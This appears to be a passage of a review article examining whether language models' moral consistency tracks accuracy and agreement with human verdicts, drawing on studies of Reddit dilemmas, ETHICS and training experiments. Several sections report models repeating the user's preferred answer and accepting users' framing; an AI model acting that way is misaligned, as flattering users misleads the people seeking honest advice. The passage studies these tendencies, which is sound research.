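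With more than two options, two wrong answers can also differ. If a model has k options and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones, the chance of agreement is p² + (1 − p)² ÷ (k − 1). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption to calculate how often two different models would agree by chance.

A model that is always wrong must be perfectly consistent on yes-or-no questions, but with four options it can change its answer and still be wrong every time. A consistency of 0.82 can therefore occur with any accuracy from 0 to about 0.90. The error rate is still at least half the flip rate, because two different answers can't both be right.

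The lowest point of the curve also moves, from p = 0.5 with two options to p = 0.25 with four. Consistency therefore rises with accuracy over a wider range, which makes a positive correlation more likely on four-option questions than on yes-or-no moral questions. This shift also means the formula doesn't explain the left side of the U that Lunardi and colleagues found, where models scoring about 25 per cent were highly consistent.

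### Opposite trends from the same answers

Studies can also disagree because they define consistency differently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into a part that stays the same from one answer to the next and a part that varies. It mainly measures the varying part as a share of total error, and finds that this share grows as models get larger.

Graham and colleagues recalculated the results for three families of openly available models on a hard subset of general-knowledge questions. By the original measure, the largest model was less coherent than the smallest in two of the three families. But in all three, two answers to the same question disagreed less often when they came from the largest model than when they came from the smallest.

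The two results are compatible because the original measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. For S and U, every wrong answer differs from the most common answer, so both models get the worst possible score of 1. T gets a perfect score of 0 because it repeats all its mistakes. The measure can help identify what kind of mistakes a model makes, but a model's score can get worse even as it changes its answer less often and makes fewer mistakes.

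### When every model scores near the top

A correlation shrinks when the models in a study differ little on one of the two measures. In an example from *Restricted Range*, a statistics lesson, grip strength correlated with a second measurement at 0.63 among 147 workers, but at only 0.47 among the 73 with the strongest grip.

R Documentation's *rangeCorrection*, a manual page for the statistics program R, gives a standard formula for recovering the full correlation from a restricted one. Turned round, it shows how much a correlation should shrink. If R is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of scores in the restricted group divided by the spread in the full group, then:

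restricted correlation = Ru ÷ √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Suppose consistency and accuracy correlate at 0.70 across all models, but a study includes only models whose consistency scores are a quarter as spread out. The expected correlation in that study is 0.24, even though the underlying relation is the same. With 30 such models, the correlation would usually not be statistically significant. The 0.24 figure is only a guide because the calculation assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout, which may not hold near the maximum score.

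The same problem affects benchmark scores. On one benchmark in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the correlation between accuracy and general capability was only 0.21 within a narrow band of ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score close to the maximum and are statistically indistinguishable.

Models are almost perfectly consistent on tests with clear questions. Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 questions, 20 times each, choosing questions that were either high-stakes or had clear-cut answers. Another model grouped the replies into incompatible positions. On average, the models held the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question, which leaves little variation in consistency to correlate with other measures.

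A narrow range weakens a correlation, but selecting models in other ways can reverse its sign. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The correlation was about 0.50 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in the subset of 188 that had detailed published scores. These models tended to be well known.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size, but controlling for size barely changed the correlation in the subset (−0.63), so size can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that selection or training style also contributes. For example, if models become well known for excelling at one test or the other, few in the subset will be weak at both, and that alone can produce a negative correlation. A comparison of moral consistency and accuracy that includes only famous chatbots could produce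 a misleading negative correlation for the same reason.

### Capability as a common cause

Consistency and accuracy can also be correlated because capability raises both. A *partial correlation* estimates how strongly two quantities would be related among models equal on a third. The calculation subtracts the correlation that the third quantity alone would produce, then rescales the result.

Suppose consistency and accuracy correlate at 0.60, consistency and capability at 0.80, and accuracy and capability at 0.75. The partial correlation is:

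(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.75) ÷ √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.75²)) = 0 ÷ 0.40 = 0

Capability accounts for the whole correlation between consistency and accuracy, so consistency can help a buyer find the more accurate models only if the buyer doesn't already know how capable they are.

Controlling for a third quantity often removes only part of a correlation. Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After they controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

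A correlation can also remain after controlling for the third quantity if that quantity is measured badly. Suppose that in the invented example a fifth of the variation in measured capability is random error. The correlations with capability would fall to about 0.72 and 0.67, and the partial correlation would be 0.23 instead of zero. Parameter count is a rough measure of capability, so a study that controls only for size could easily find a relation between consistency and accuracy that is due only to capability.

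There is good evidence that capability affects accuracy on moral benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of 0.82 between chat models' scores on ETHICS and a general capability score based on 12 other benchmarks. No comparable figure exists for moral consistency across many models. If the correlation between consistency and capability were 0.50, capability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.41 between consistency and accuracy (0.82 × 0.50).

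Capability could also produce a negative correlation. In the same study, more capable models were more inclined to repeat the user's preferred answer, and resistance to doing so correlated with capability at −0.67. If a consistency test counted answer changes caused by the user's opinion, and its scores followed that pattern, capability alone would produce a correlation of about −0.55 with accuracy on ETHICS. The models in that study are old, and the newer vision-language models that Liu, Wang and colleagues tested don't show a uniform trend of this kind. Still, the sign can depend on which changes the consistency test includes.

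A positive correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence of any special link between consistency and accuracy, because models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on most others. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers 421 models, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

### Data that would separate the explanations

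If capability is the common cause, the correlation should be strong among models of varied capability and close to zero among equally capable ones. If a narrow range of scores is hiding a relation, that relation should appear when researchers add harder questions or weaker models. If models differ mainly in how often they repeat mistakes, equally accurate models should differ in how often two of their answers are both wrong. All three explanations could be partly true.

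Testing them requires many models, including several at each level of capability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and uses 15. With 15 models and no true correlation, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27, so a sample of that size can distinguish a very strong correlation from zero, but not a moderate one.

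Researchers also need the models' answers to individual questions, which Goel and colleagues urge them to publish alongside overall scores. Liu shows that two independent answers per question, checked against a reference answer, are enough to estimate both accuracy and the variance v, and therefore to distinguish a model like T from one like U.

Some consistency measures need more repetitions, such as how often a model departs from its own most common answer, which Nowak (2025) studies in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*. For U the true rate is 40 per cent, but two answers per question would give an estimate of 24 per cent on average, because two answers often agree by chance. By Nowak's analysis, the best way to divide 10,000 answers is to ask about 63 questions 160 times each. The flip rate can be estimated from two answers per question without this bias, so 10,000 answers could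 cover 5,000 questions.

Experiments that change consistency without changing capability would be even more informative. Graham and colleagues tested six versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow material, such as insecure computer code or politically slanted economics. All six contradicted themselves more than the ordinary chatbots did, yet four of them scored within one percentage point of the original GPT-4.1 on a mathematics benchmark. The test counted only contradictions, but 30 of its questions concern clear-cut values, such as whether someone who finds a wallet may keep the cash and post the rest back. Scoring the answers to these questions against a reference would show whether moral accuracy falls with consistency even when mathematical ability doesn't.

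## Whether steadier verdicts agree more with people

Because there is no independent list of right moral answers, many researchers compare models' answers with people's. The distinction between steadier answers and steadier models matters here too. If a model wavers mainly on the dilemmas that divide people, its steadier verdicts would usually be the more popular ones. Yet the steadiest of several models could still be the furthest from public opinion.

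### Where a model wavers

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assign blame in their 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. They collected about 35,000 verdicts on the original posts and about 129,000 on altered versions. The five possible verdicts were that the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or there was too little information. Changes of point of view flipped verdicts about three times as often as surface edits did. Across all the alterations, 58 per cent of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, so most flips would have mattered to the person asking.

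A verdict was more likely to flip if the model's repeated verdicts on the original post had been inconsistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's fitted curves give a 15 to 25 per cent chance of a flip where those verdicts were almost unanimous, and 35 to 55 per cent where they split roughly ten to five. The correlations between inconsistency and flipping run from 0.23 to 0.49 in the main text but from 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract. For the lower range, the researchers measured inconsistency on 14 of 15 runs and counted flips against the remaining one, so a single odd answer couldn't raise both measures. They don't explain the higher range, so the lower one is safer to use.

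Flip rates also varied by verdict. The study reports that 54.0 per cent of "no one at fault" verdicts and 50.6 per cent of "everyone at fault" verdicts flipped, compared with 29.8 per cent for "narrator at fault" and 8.9 per cent for "other party at fault". The order is probably right, but the sizes are doubtful. "Other party at fault" makes up 55.6 per cent of the original verdicts, so at these rates roughly 18 per cent or more of all verdicts would have flipped, but the study's overall figure is 12.4 per cent. The paper also gives a different rate for "no one at fault" elsewhere, 30.2 per cent.

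Rare verdicts would flip more often than common ones even if alterations were equally likely to affect every dilemma. Suppose an alteration sometimes makes a model pick a new verdict at random, in its usual proportions. The new verdict would be "other party at fault" more than half the time, so a dilemma that already had that verdict would flip in only 44.4% of these redraws, while one with a rare verdict would nearly always flip. This could make rare verdicts flip at most 2.25 times as often (1 ÷ 0.444). Even with the lower figure, "no one at fault" flipped more than three times as often as "other party at fault", which is more than this effect can explain.

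A small edit to a post can change a model's verdict. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. The new sentence is more than a rewording, because it reveals something about his attitude, but the events he describes are the same.

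### Whether people split on the same dilemmas

A verdict that blames everyone or no one suggests a close call, and people may well disagree about these dilemmas too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not compare the models' verdicts with those of Reddit's users, so their study does not show whether people do.

Some older evidence comes from Scherrer and colleagues, who found in 2023 that most of the models they tested chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were uncertain in hard ones. But some models were uncertain even in clear cases, because their answers depended on how the question was phrased. Several commercial models had firm preferences in the hard cases and tended to agree with one another. "Hard" describes how the team designed the cases rather than how people voted on them.

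*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared seven models' verdicts on 10,826 earlier posts from the same forum with about 476,000 comments in which people gave their own verdicts. Each model received the forum's five verdicts and judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each one twice because of the cost. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison, the more often a model blamed the same party when it judged a post repeatedly, the larger the average share of commenters who also blamed that party, whether it was the narrator or the other party. Llama 2 and Gemma showed no clear relationship. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79 per cent of posts, so its repeated verdicts mostly reflected a general tendency to do so.

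Posts that drew mixed verdicts from the four commercial models also tended to divide people. This is an average over thousands of posts, and two or three answers are only a rough guide to any single post. Commenters can also read one another's verdicts before writing their own, which may make them look more united than independent voters would.

Different models also seem to have difficulty with the same dilemmas. In their later study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the written reasoning of three models and noted when a model rechecked its conclusion. The models agreed on 24.6 per cent of the dilemmas that prompted the most checking and 81.7 per cent of those that prompted the least. This fits the idea that the difficulty lies in the dilemmas, although models trained on similar text could also share weaknesses.

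### Steady verdicts that contradict each other

Steadiness is less informative when comparing models, because different models can steadily give different verdicts. In the later study, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1 per cent of the original posts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 93.8 per cent, Qwen2.5 on 90.2 per cent and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6 per cent. But any two of these models agreed on only 63.4 to 77.3 per cent of posts, averaging 70.8 per cent.

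Wavering can't explain all of this disagreement. GPT-4.1 and Claude disagreed on at least 22.7 per cent of posts, and one or both wavered on at most 10.1 per cent (3.9 + 6.2). On the remaining 12.6 per cent or more, at least about 370 posts, each model gave the same verdict all three times but the two models disagreed. At most one of them can be right on any of these posts, or match what most people think.

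The rule that the error rate is at least half the flip rate also applies to pairs of models. If each dilemma has one right verdict, an average disagreement of 29.2 per cent means the four models are wrong at least 14.6 per cent of the time on average.

A flip can also bring a model closer to the others. On dilemmas where an alteration changed at least one model's verdict, agreement among the models rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points, so some flips evidently moved an outlier to the more common view.

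### The steadiest models and Reddit's verdict

Reddit's official verdict on a post is the one in the most popular comment. In one post from the 2025 study, a woman describes refusing to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious 18-year-old sister. The top comment blamed the woman. Two of the seven models agreed, two blamed the sister, two blamed no one and one blamed both. The two steadiest models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4, disagreed with Reddit and with each other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post because its verdicts varied, so it is not typical.

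The table shows how well each model agreed with itself on repeated runs and with Reddit's official verdict, measured across all the posts with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha corrects for matches expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Model | Agreement with itself | Agreement with Reddit | Most common verdict |
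|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 | 0.17 | Other party at fault (87%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.34 | Other party at fault (75%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | −0.52 | No one at fault (39%) |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 | 0.21 | Other party at fault (88%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | Other party at fault (55%) |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | −0.03 | Other party at fault (61%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | −0.29 | Narrator at fault (79%) |

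The two kinds of agreement correlate at about 0.43, well below the 0.75 needed for statistical significance with seven models. Without Mistral, the correlation rises to about 0.84, which would be significant for six models. Mistral seems to have misinterpreted the task. Users of the forum, "Am I the Asshole?", apply the word to anyone who is at fault, but Mistral judged whether the insult really fitted. It usually blamed either no one or everyone, and its verdicts were fairly steady because it kept making the same mistake.

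It would be unfair to drop Mistral just because it doesn't fit the pattern. The higher correlation without it also mostly reflects the difference between four larger commercial models and two small open ones. Capability could explain that difference, since larger models tend to be closer to human choices in the Moral Machine experiments. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku was the steadiest, but it agreed with Reddit only half as well as GPT-4 and about as well as GPT-3.5, the least steady of the four.

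Alpha can also rank models differently from a simple consistency score because it discounts matches expected by chance. The published figures imply that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 each repeated a verdict about 77 or 78 per cent of the time, but Llama 2's alpha is 0.37 and GPT-3.5's is 0.60. Llama 2's is lower because it gave one verdict so often that many of its repeated answers would match by chance.

The discount is useful for measuring agreement with people. A program that always blamed the other party would be perfectly consistent and would match Reddit's verdict on 76.4 per cent of posts, but its alpha would be about −0.1.

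### Matching the majority or matching the split

A single official verdict doesn't show how many people disagreed with it. The table shows that the more divided people are on a yes-or-no question, the harder it is to both answer consistently and match their split.

| How people split | Gap from people if the model always gives the majority answer | Flip rate if the model matches the split |
|---|---|---|
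| 99 to 1 | 1 point | 2% |
| 90 to 10 | 10 points | 18% |
| 75 to 25 | 25 points | 37.5% |
| 60 to 40 | 40 points | 48% |

When people split 60 to 40 on a question, a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with the majority 100 per cent of the time, while a model that gives each answer as often as people do agrees with the majority only 60 per cent of the time. The first model is also more likely to agree with a person chosen at random (60 per cent, against 52), but its answers don't show that four people in ten disagree.

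Russo and colleagues measured this gap on 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, with about 32 human judgments for each. To make it harder for models to recall the original comments, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post in neutral language and kept only the 7 per cent of posts that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They sorted the dilemmas into five almost equal groups by the size of the majority, from 50–60 per cent to 90–100 per cent.

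The GPT models differed from people by an average of about 25 percentage points. The gap was small on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but grew to about 34 points where people were almost evenly divided. On those divided dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict repeatedly, usually "acceptable".

An average gap of 25 points is hard to interpret by itself. On these dilemmas, a perfectly consistent model that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of about 25 points, and so would a model that was as inconsistent as possible because it tossed a coin each time. The coin-tossing model would be furthest from people when people agreed with each other, while the majority-verdict model would be furthest when people were divided. The real models were also furthest from people when people were divided.

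Russo and colleagues did not measure consistency, but they tested ten models at temperature 0, where answers hardly vary, and at temperature 1. All ten were closer to the human split at temperature 1. Their average gap from it fell from 35 points to 29, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 41 to 29. Greater consistency therefore probably moved these models further from the human split. Always siding with the majority would have produced a gap of only about 25 points, so at temperature 0 the models must also have sided with the minority fairly often.

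The researchers also tried to bring models closer to the split. Before each answer, they gave the model a few moral values, drawn at random in rough proportion to how often people mention them when discussing similar topics. This reduced the average gap to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best alternative, a panel of different models. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5.

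These results may be too favorable, because the proportions came from the same collection of human comments that the researchers used for the test. With 32 answers to an evenly divided dilemma, chance would also leave an average gap of about 7 points, even if the model's underlying probabilities matched the human split exactly.

If a model matches the split among people by varying its verdict, most users will see only one answer, and those who get the minority view won't know that most people disagree. Russo and colleagues suggest giving several moral perspectives in a single reply. A model could describe a 60–40 split the same way every time, which would keep it consistent without hiding the disagreement.

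### Models that are more decisive than people

Newer models often have firm preferences on dilemmas that divide people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas adapted from the hard cases in Scherrer and colleagues' 2023 study. In one, a gang is holding hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times, in the same six forms as in the 2023 study. Many models in that study had been close to evenly divided on such cases, but most of the newer ones strongly favoured one option, usually the one that obeyed a moral rule such as "do not kill".

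Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. On 12 of them, between 30 and 70 per cent of people chose to break the rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models gave similarly mixed answers on no more than four.

These models were only moderately close to people's preferences. The researchers classified each dilemma by whether people were mostly for breaking the rule, mostly against it, or divided, with 40 to 60 per cent for it. They classified each model's answers in the same way. GPT-4o mini matched people most often, on 13 of the 20 dilemmas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched them on 10. Only about 33 people judged each version of a dilemma, so another sample could easily have moved some dilemmas into a different group.

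Less decisive models did not necessarily agree more with people. Llama 2 7B and an early Mistral 7B gave mixed answers about as often as people did, but their answers fell in the same group as people's on only six or seven of the 20 dilemmas. The models' mixed answers were often on different dilemmas from people's.

People's verdicts also change when a dilemma is altered. Sauter and Schirmer altered the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims the decision-maker's family or friends. Support for breaking the rule rose by 8, 11 and 12 percentage points respectively among the people surveyed. Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to the spelled-out benefits.

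Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether a model's verdicts shifted on the same dilemmas as theirs. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched people on only seven of the 20 dilemmas, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61, compared with 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so most of the published correlations could be due to chance. Still, a consistency score that counted shifts like people's as errors would penalise a model for responding as people do.

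### What agreement with people is worth

A model can reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues had annotators and models choose reasons as well as verdicts for many of their 500 ETHICS items. In one item, a driver refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators said the theft was irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models cited moral wrongness, because they had judged the theft instead of the excuse.

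The same difference appeared across the items about duties and excuses. The annotators' most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9 per cent), while for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 it was that something was morally wrong (57.0 per cent).

But people also differ from one another in the reasons they choose. For items about everyday morality, annotators could choose several principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in chosen principles was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. The three leading models overlapped with one another much more, at 0.69. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the reason a model chooses may not be what produced its verdict.

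Russo and colleagues found that models' written explanations drew on a similarly narrow range of values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

The human labels are also less reliable than a majority verdict suggests. Pairs of annotators in Machidon and colleagues' study agreed on 88.1 per cent of labels on average. With three annotators and two possible labels, that means they split two to one on about 18 per cent of the items. On those items, the reference answer would have reversed if one person in the majority had chosen the other label. All the annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background.

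Machidon and colleagues also criticise the ETHICS benchmark. They selected their 500 items because many of the original ones are too shallow. A model can answer these by judging factual plausibility or spotting an obvious word, without weighing any moral considerations.

Reddit has many more voters, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that its users are mostly young, tend to be more educated, and lean male and liberal or libertarian. They warn that agreeing with these users does not necessarily mean that alignment has succeeded.

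Measured agreement also depends on how researchers ask for the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, 22.5 per cent of verdicts changed. They also tried giving models only the post, with no request for a verdict, and used a second model to classify the replies. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. The second model often disagreed with human readers about which of the five categories a reply belonged to, but it was much more reliable on whether the reply blamed the narrator. Someone who just asks for advice may therefore get a gentler answer than the one researchers compare with people's verdicts.

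Human labels are still useful when people agree. If nearly everyone in several different groups condemns an act, a model that repeatedly approves of it is probably wrong. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a dilemma that splits people 60 to 40, because another group of voters or another way of pooling their votes could reverse the answer. Russo and colleagues suspect that people rely on moral advice most in these divisive cases, since most people already know the answer in clear ones, such as whether it's wrong to steal from a young child.

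## What happens when consistency becomes the target

The correlations in the earlier sections describe models as researchers found them. They don't show what happens when a developer deliberately raises a model's consistency score, because some ways of raising it don't improve the verdicts.

One way to raise consistency is to train the model to always give its most common answer. If it gets a yes-or-no question right 60 per cent of the time, it will then get it right every time, but if it gets a question right 40 per cent of the time, it will then always get it wrong. Suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 40 per cent chance on each of another 30. The training raises consistency, measured as the chance that two answers to the same question match, from 52 to 100 per cent, and accuracy from 54 to 70 per cent. If the numbers of questions are swapped,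 consistency rises by the same amount but accuracy falls from 46 to 30 per cent.

### A model rewarded for good arguments

For *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model on moral dilemmas, hoping that learning to argue well would also teach it to judge well. To find the dilemmas, the team had a large version of Gemma 4 search *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* for conflicts between two duties. Its instructions gave the example of a man who steals bread for his sister's starving child, which sets compassion against obedience to the law. Gemma found 185 conflicts and wrote each as a set of logical statements. A logic program then confirmed that in 156 of them a person could fulfil either duty but not both.

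A smaller Gemma 4 model, with about 4 billion parameters, wrote arguments about each dilemma from five ethical positions, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. It wrote eight arguments at a time, then judged all 28 pairs itself, once in each order. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the winning arguments, which made the model more likely to write similar ones.

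The team compared the model before and after training on three other sets of questions:

- **Option order.** The model judged the 680 hard dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues wrote in 2023, with the two options in both orders.
- **Advice.** The model replied to 1,391 posts about everyday conflicts, each told from both sides. One measure was how often it sided with the narrator both times. Another was how often it accepted the user's framing. For example, someone might ask how to make a sister apologise, and a reply that accepts the framing would offer tactics without asking whether the sister owes an apology.
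- **Fables.** The model chose the moral of a fable from five options. The test used 709 classical fables and altered versions of them.

The table also includes the untrained model's results when its prompt contained four example answers.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, four tailored examples | Untrained, four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
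| Sides with the narrator both times | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training more than halved the flip rate and made the advice much more direct, but it did not clearly improve any of the three measures of moral judgment. The model sided with both narrators about as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often, and did worse on the fables.

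The framing figures are the least certain because the model scored its own replies. When the larger Gemma scored the same replies, the share that accepted the user's framing rose from 54.3 per cent before training to 58.6 per cent afterwards. Both models' scores show a rise, but their levels differ too much for either set to be a reliable estimate of the rate by itself.

Siding with both narrators means giving opposite verdicts on the same conflict, which is also inconsistent unless neither person was at fault. So the model became more consistent when the options swapped places, but hardly more consistent when the narrator changed. It became less consistent when judging arguments. Reversing the order of two human-written arguments changed its preference in 38.5 per cent of pairs after training, compared with 29.9 per cent before.

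The experiment shows fairly clearly that a model's flip rate can halve without its moral judgment getting better. The evidence that training made the model's judgment worse is weaker. Accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4.8, but finding the moral of a fable is partly a test of reading comprehension.

### Why the model became decisive

On its second pass through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" more often than on its first, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Its sentences were shorter, and it weighed one duty against the other less. Of the features tracked, words like "must" and "should" had the strongest positive link with the reward. As the judge, the model favoured arguments that sounded decided, so as the writer it learned to sound that way. It also used "may" and "might" more often, so it didn't simply become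 dogmatic.

The team suggests this habit also explains why the model accepted more of the users' framing. If training rewards reaching a verdict, the easiest premise to start from is the one in the prompt. They did not test whether decisiveness and acceptance of framing rose together during training.

The training task is another possible explanation. Each prompt required the model to argue strictly from one assigned ethical theory and finish with a clear recommendation, so the model was trained to reach firm conclusions within whichever framework it was given.

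Two further training runs, each with one change to the method, did not remove the problem. The first applied the training signal to the reasoning the model writes before answering, as well as to the visible answers used in the main run. Accuracy on the fables recovered by 2.1 percentage points, but the model accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often than after the main run. The second run replaced the dilemmas from novels with machine-written ones. Flip rates in both runs were within about one point of the main run's, and the models sided with both narrators 3.7 and 4.6 points more often.

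### Four examples instead of training

Four example answers in the prompt reduced flips more than training did. However, the 2.1 per cent flip rate and the 29.0 per cent framing acceptance come from different sets of examples. The team chose examples meant to keep verdicts steady across framings for the dilemmas, and examples of replies that don't flatter the user for the advice posts. The results therefore don't show that one prompt made the model both more consistent and more accepting of the user's framing.

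The examples for the advice posts reduced how often the model sided with both narrators, from 45.3 to 26.8 per cent. This is the study's clearest improvement in judgment, and it came from examples that targeted the fault directly. Random examples made the model accept the user's framing in 81.4 per cent of its replies.

Examples also made the model more likely to label a dilemma as having no resolution, even when the answer was clear. It did this in 5 of 587 clear cases without examples, 32 with the tailored examples and 103 with random ones. Part of the fall in flips may therefore come from the model making no choice in either order.

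The study has other limits. The team trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, so another run might give somewhat different results. They tested the effect of reordering the options but not of paraphrasing. They rewarded good arguments, and the lower flip rate was a side effect, so rewarding matching verdicts directly might affect judgment differently.

### Giving the model a rule

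In their 2024 SaGE study, Bonagiri and colleagues tried a simpler way to raise consistency. Before GPT-3.5 answered a moral question, they gave it a human-written rule of thumb for that question. On 500 handpicked questions, the model's SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548.

The real gain may be 0.07 instead of 0.11. The experiment gives GPT-3.5's baseline score as 0.438, but in the study's main results that is GPT-4's score, and GPT-3.5's is 0.478. The other baseline figures exactly match GPT-3.5's main results, so the team probably took the baseline from there and copied one number from the wrong row. In that case, the baseline and the improved score would also come from different sets of questions.

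The method also makes some increase in consistency almost inevitable, because a model that has just been given a rule is likely to repeat it in every answer.

The result does not show whether the rule was a good one. If a model read "keep your promises" before each version of Nadia's story, it would probably say every time that cancelling on her friend was wrong. If it read "family comes first" instead, it would probably call cancelling acceptable every time. Either rule would raise its consistency, even though the verdicts would be opposite.

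Bonagiri and colleagues say that they do not judge whether any rule is right, and they treat agreement with human morals as a later problem. Researchers could test whether the score responds to the quality of a rule by giving the model good and bad rules for the same questions. If both raised the score equally, the score would be measuring how well the model follows instructions.

### Choosing answers that fit together

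Some training methods do improve accuracy by making a model's answers more coherent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with a pretrained model, which has had no training as a chatbot. They give it a set of claims without saying which are true. A search program looks for true-or-false labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from the others. The program starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

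This kind of coherence concerns how well a model's answers to different questions fit together, unlike paraphrase or resampling consistency. In one example, the model labels two pairs of opposing claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. The model could label both lying and cheating as more harmless without contradicting itself. It rejects those labels only because it has learned from its training text that people consider both harmful.

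Wen and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The table compares the accuracy of models that learned from their own labels with that of models that learned from other labels.

| Task | Model's own labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference answers) |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference answers) |
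| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotators) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (reference answers) |

People were right only about 60 per cent of the time on the blog task, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would not have. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A scoring model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained on human labels. The assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

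Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to moral questions. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 65 per cent accurate when simply asked, while the labels from the coherence search were 86 per cent accurate. On questions about duties and justice, accuracy rose from about 58 to 80 per cent. On most of the ETHICS tasks, training a model on these labels worked about as well as training it on human labels.

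Accuracy rose much less on the utilitarian questions, from 52 to 60 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. But these questions ask which of two events is more pleasant, and the events can be very similar. In one pair, a little brother giggles during hide-and-seek in the first event and gets tired enough to nap without whining in the second. The model may have found no clear pattern to follow.

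Another of their tests used claims that various groups of people have basic rights, such as the right to defend themselves against a criminal charge. The error rate was 4.1 per cent with coherent labels, compared with 12.0 per cent for the pretrained models and 9.9 per cent for the chatbots. This is weaker evidence for the method because the right answer appears to be "true" for every claim. Identical labels are easy to predict from one another, and Wen and colleagues had to guard against the search giving every claim the same label.

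The ETHICS results are more convincing, but they concern questions on which nearly everyone agreed. They show that coherence can help recover widely shared moral judgments from a pretrained model, but not that it can settle a dilemma that divides people.

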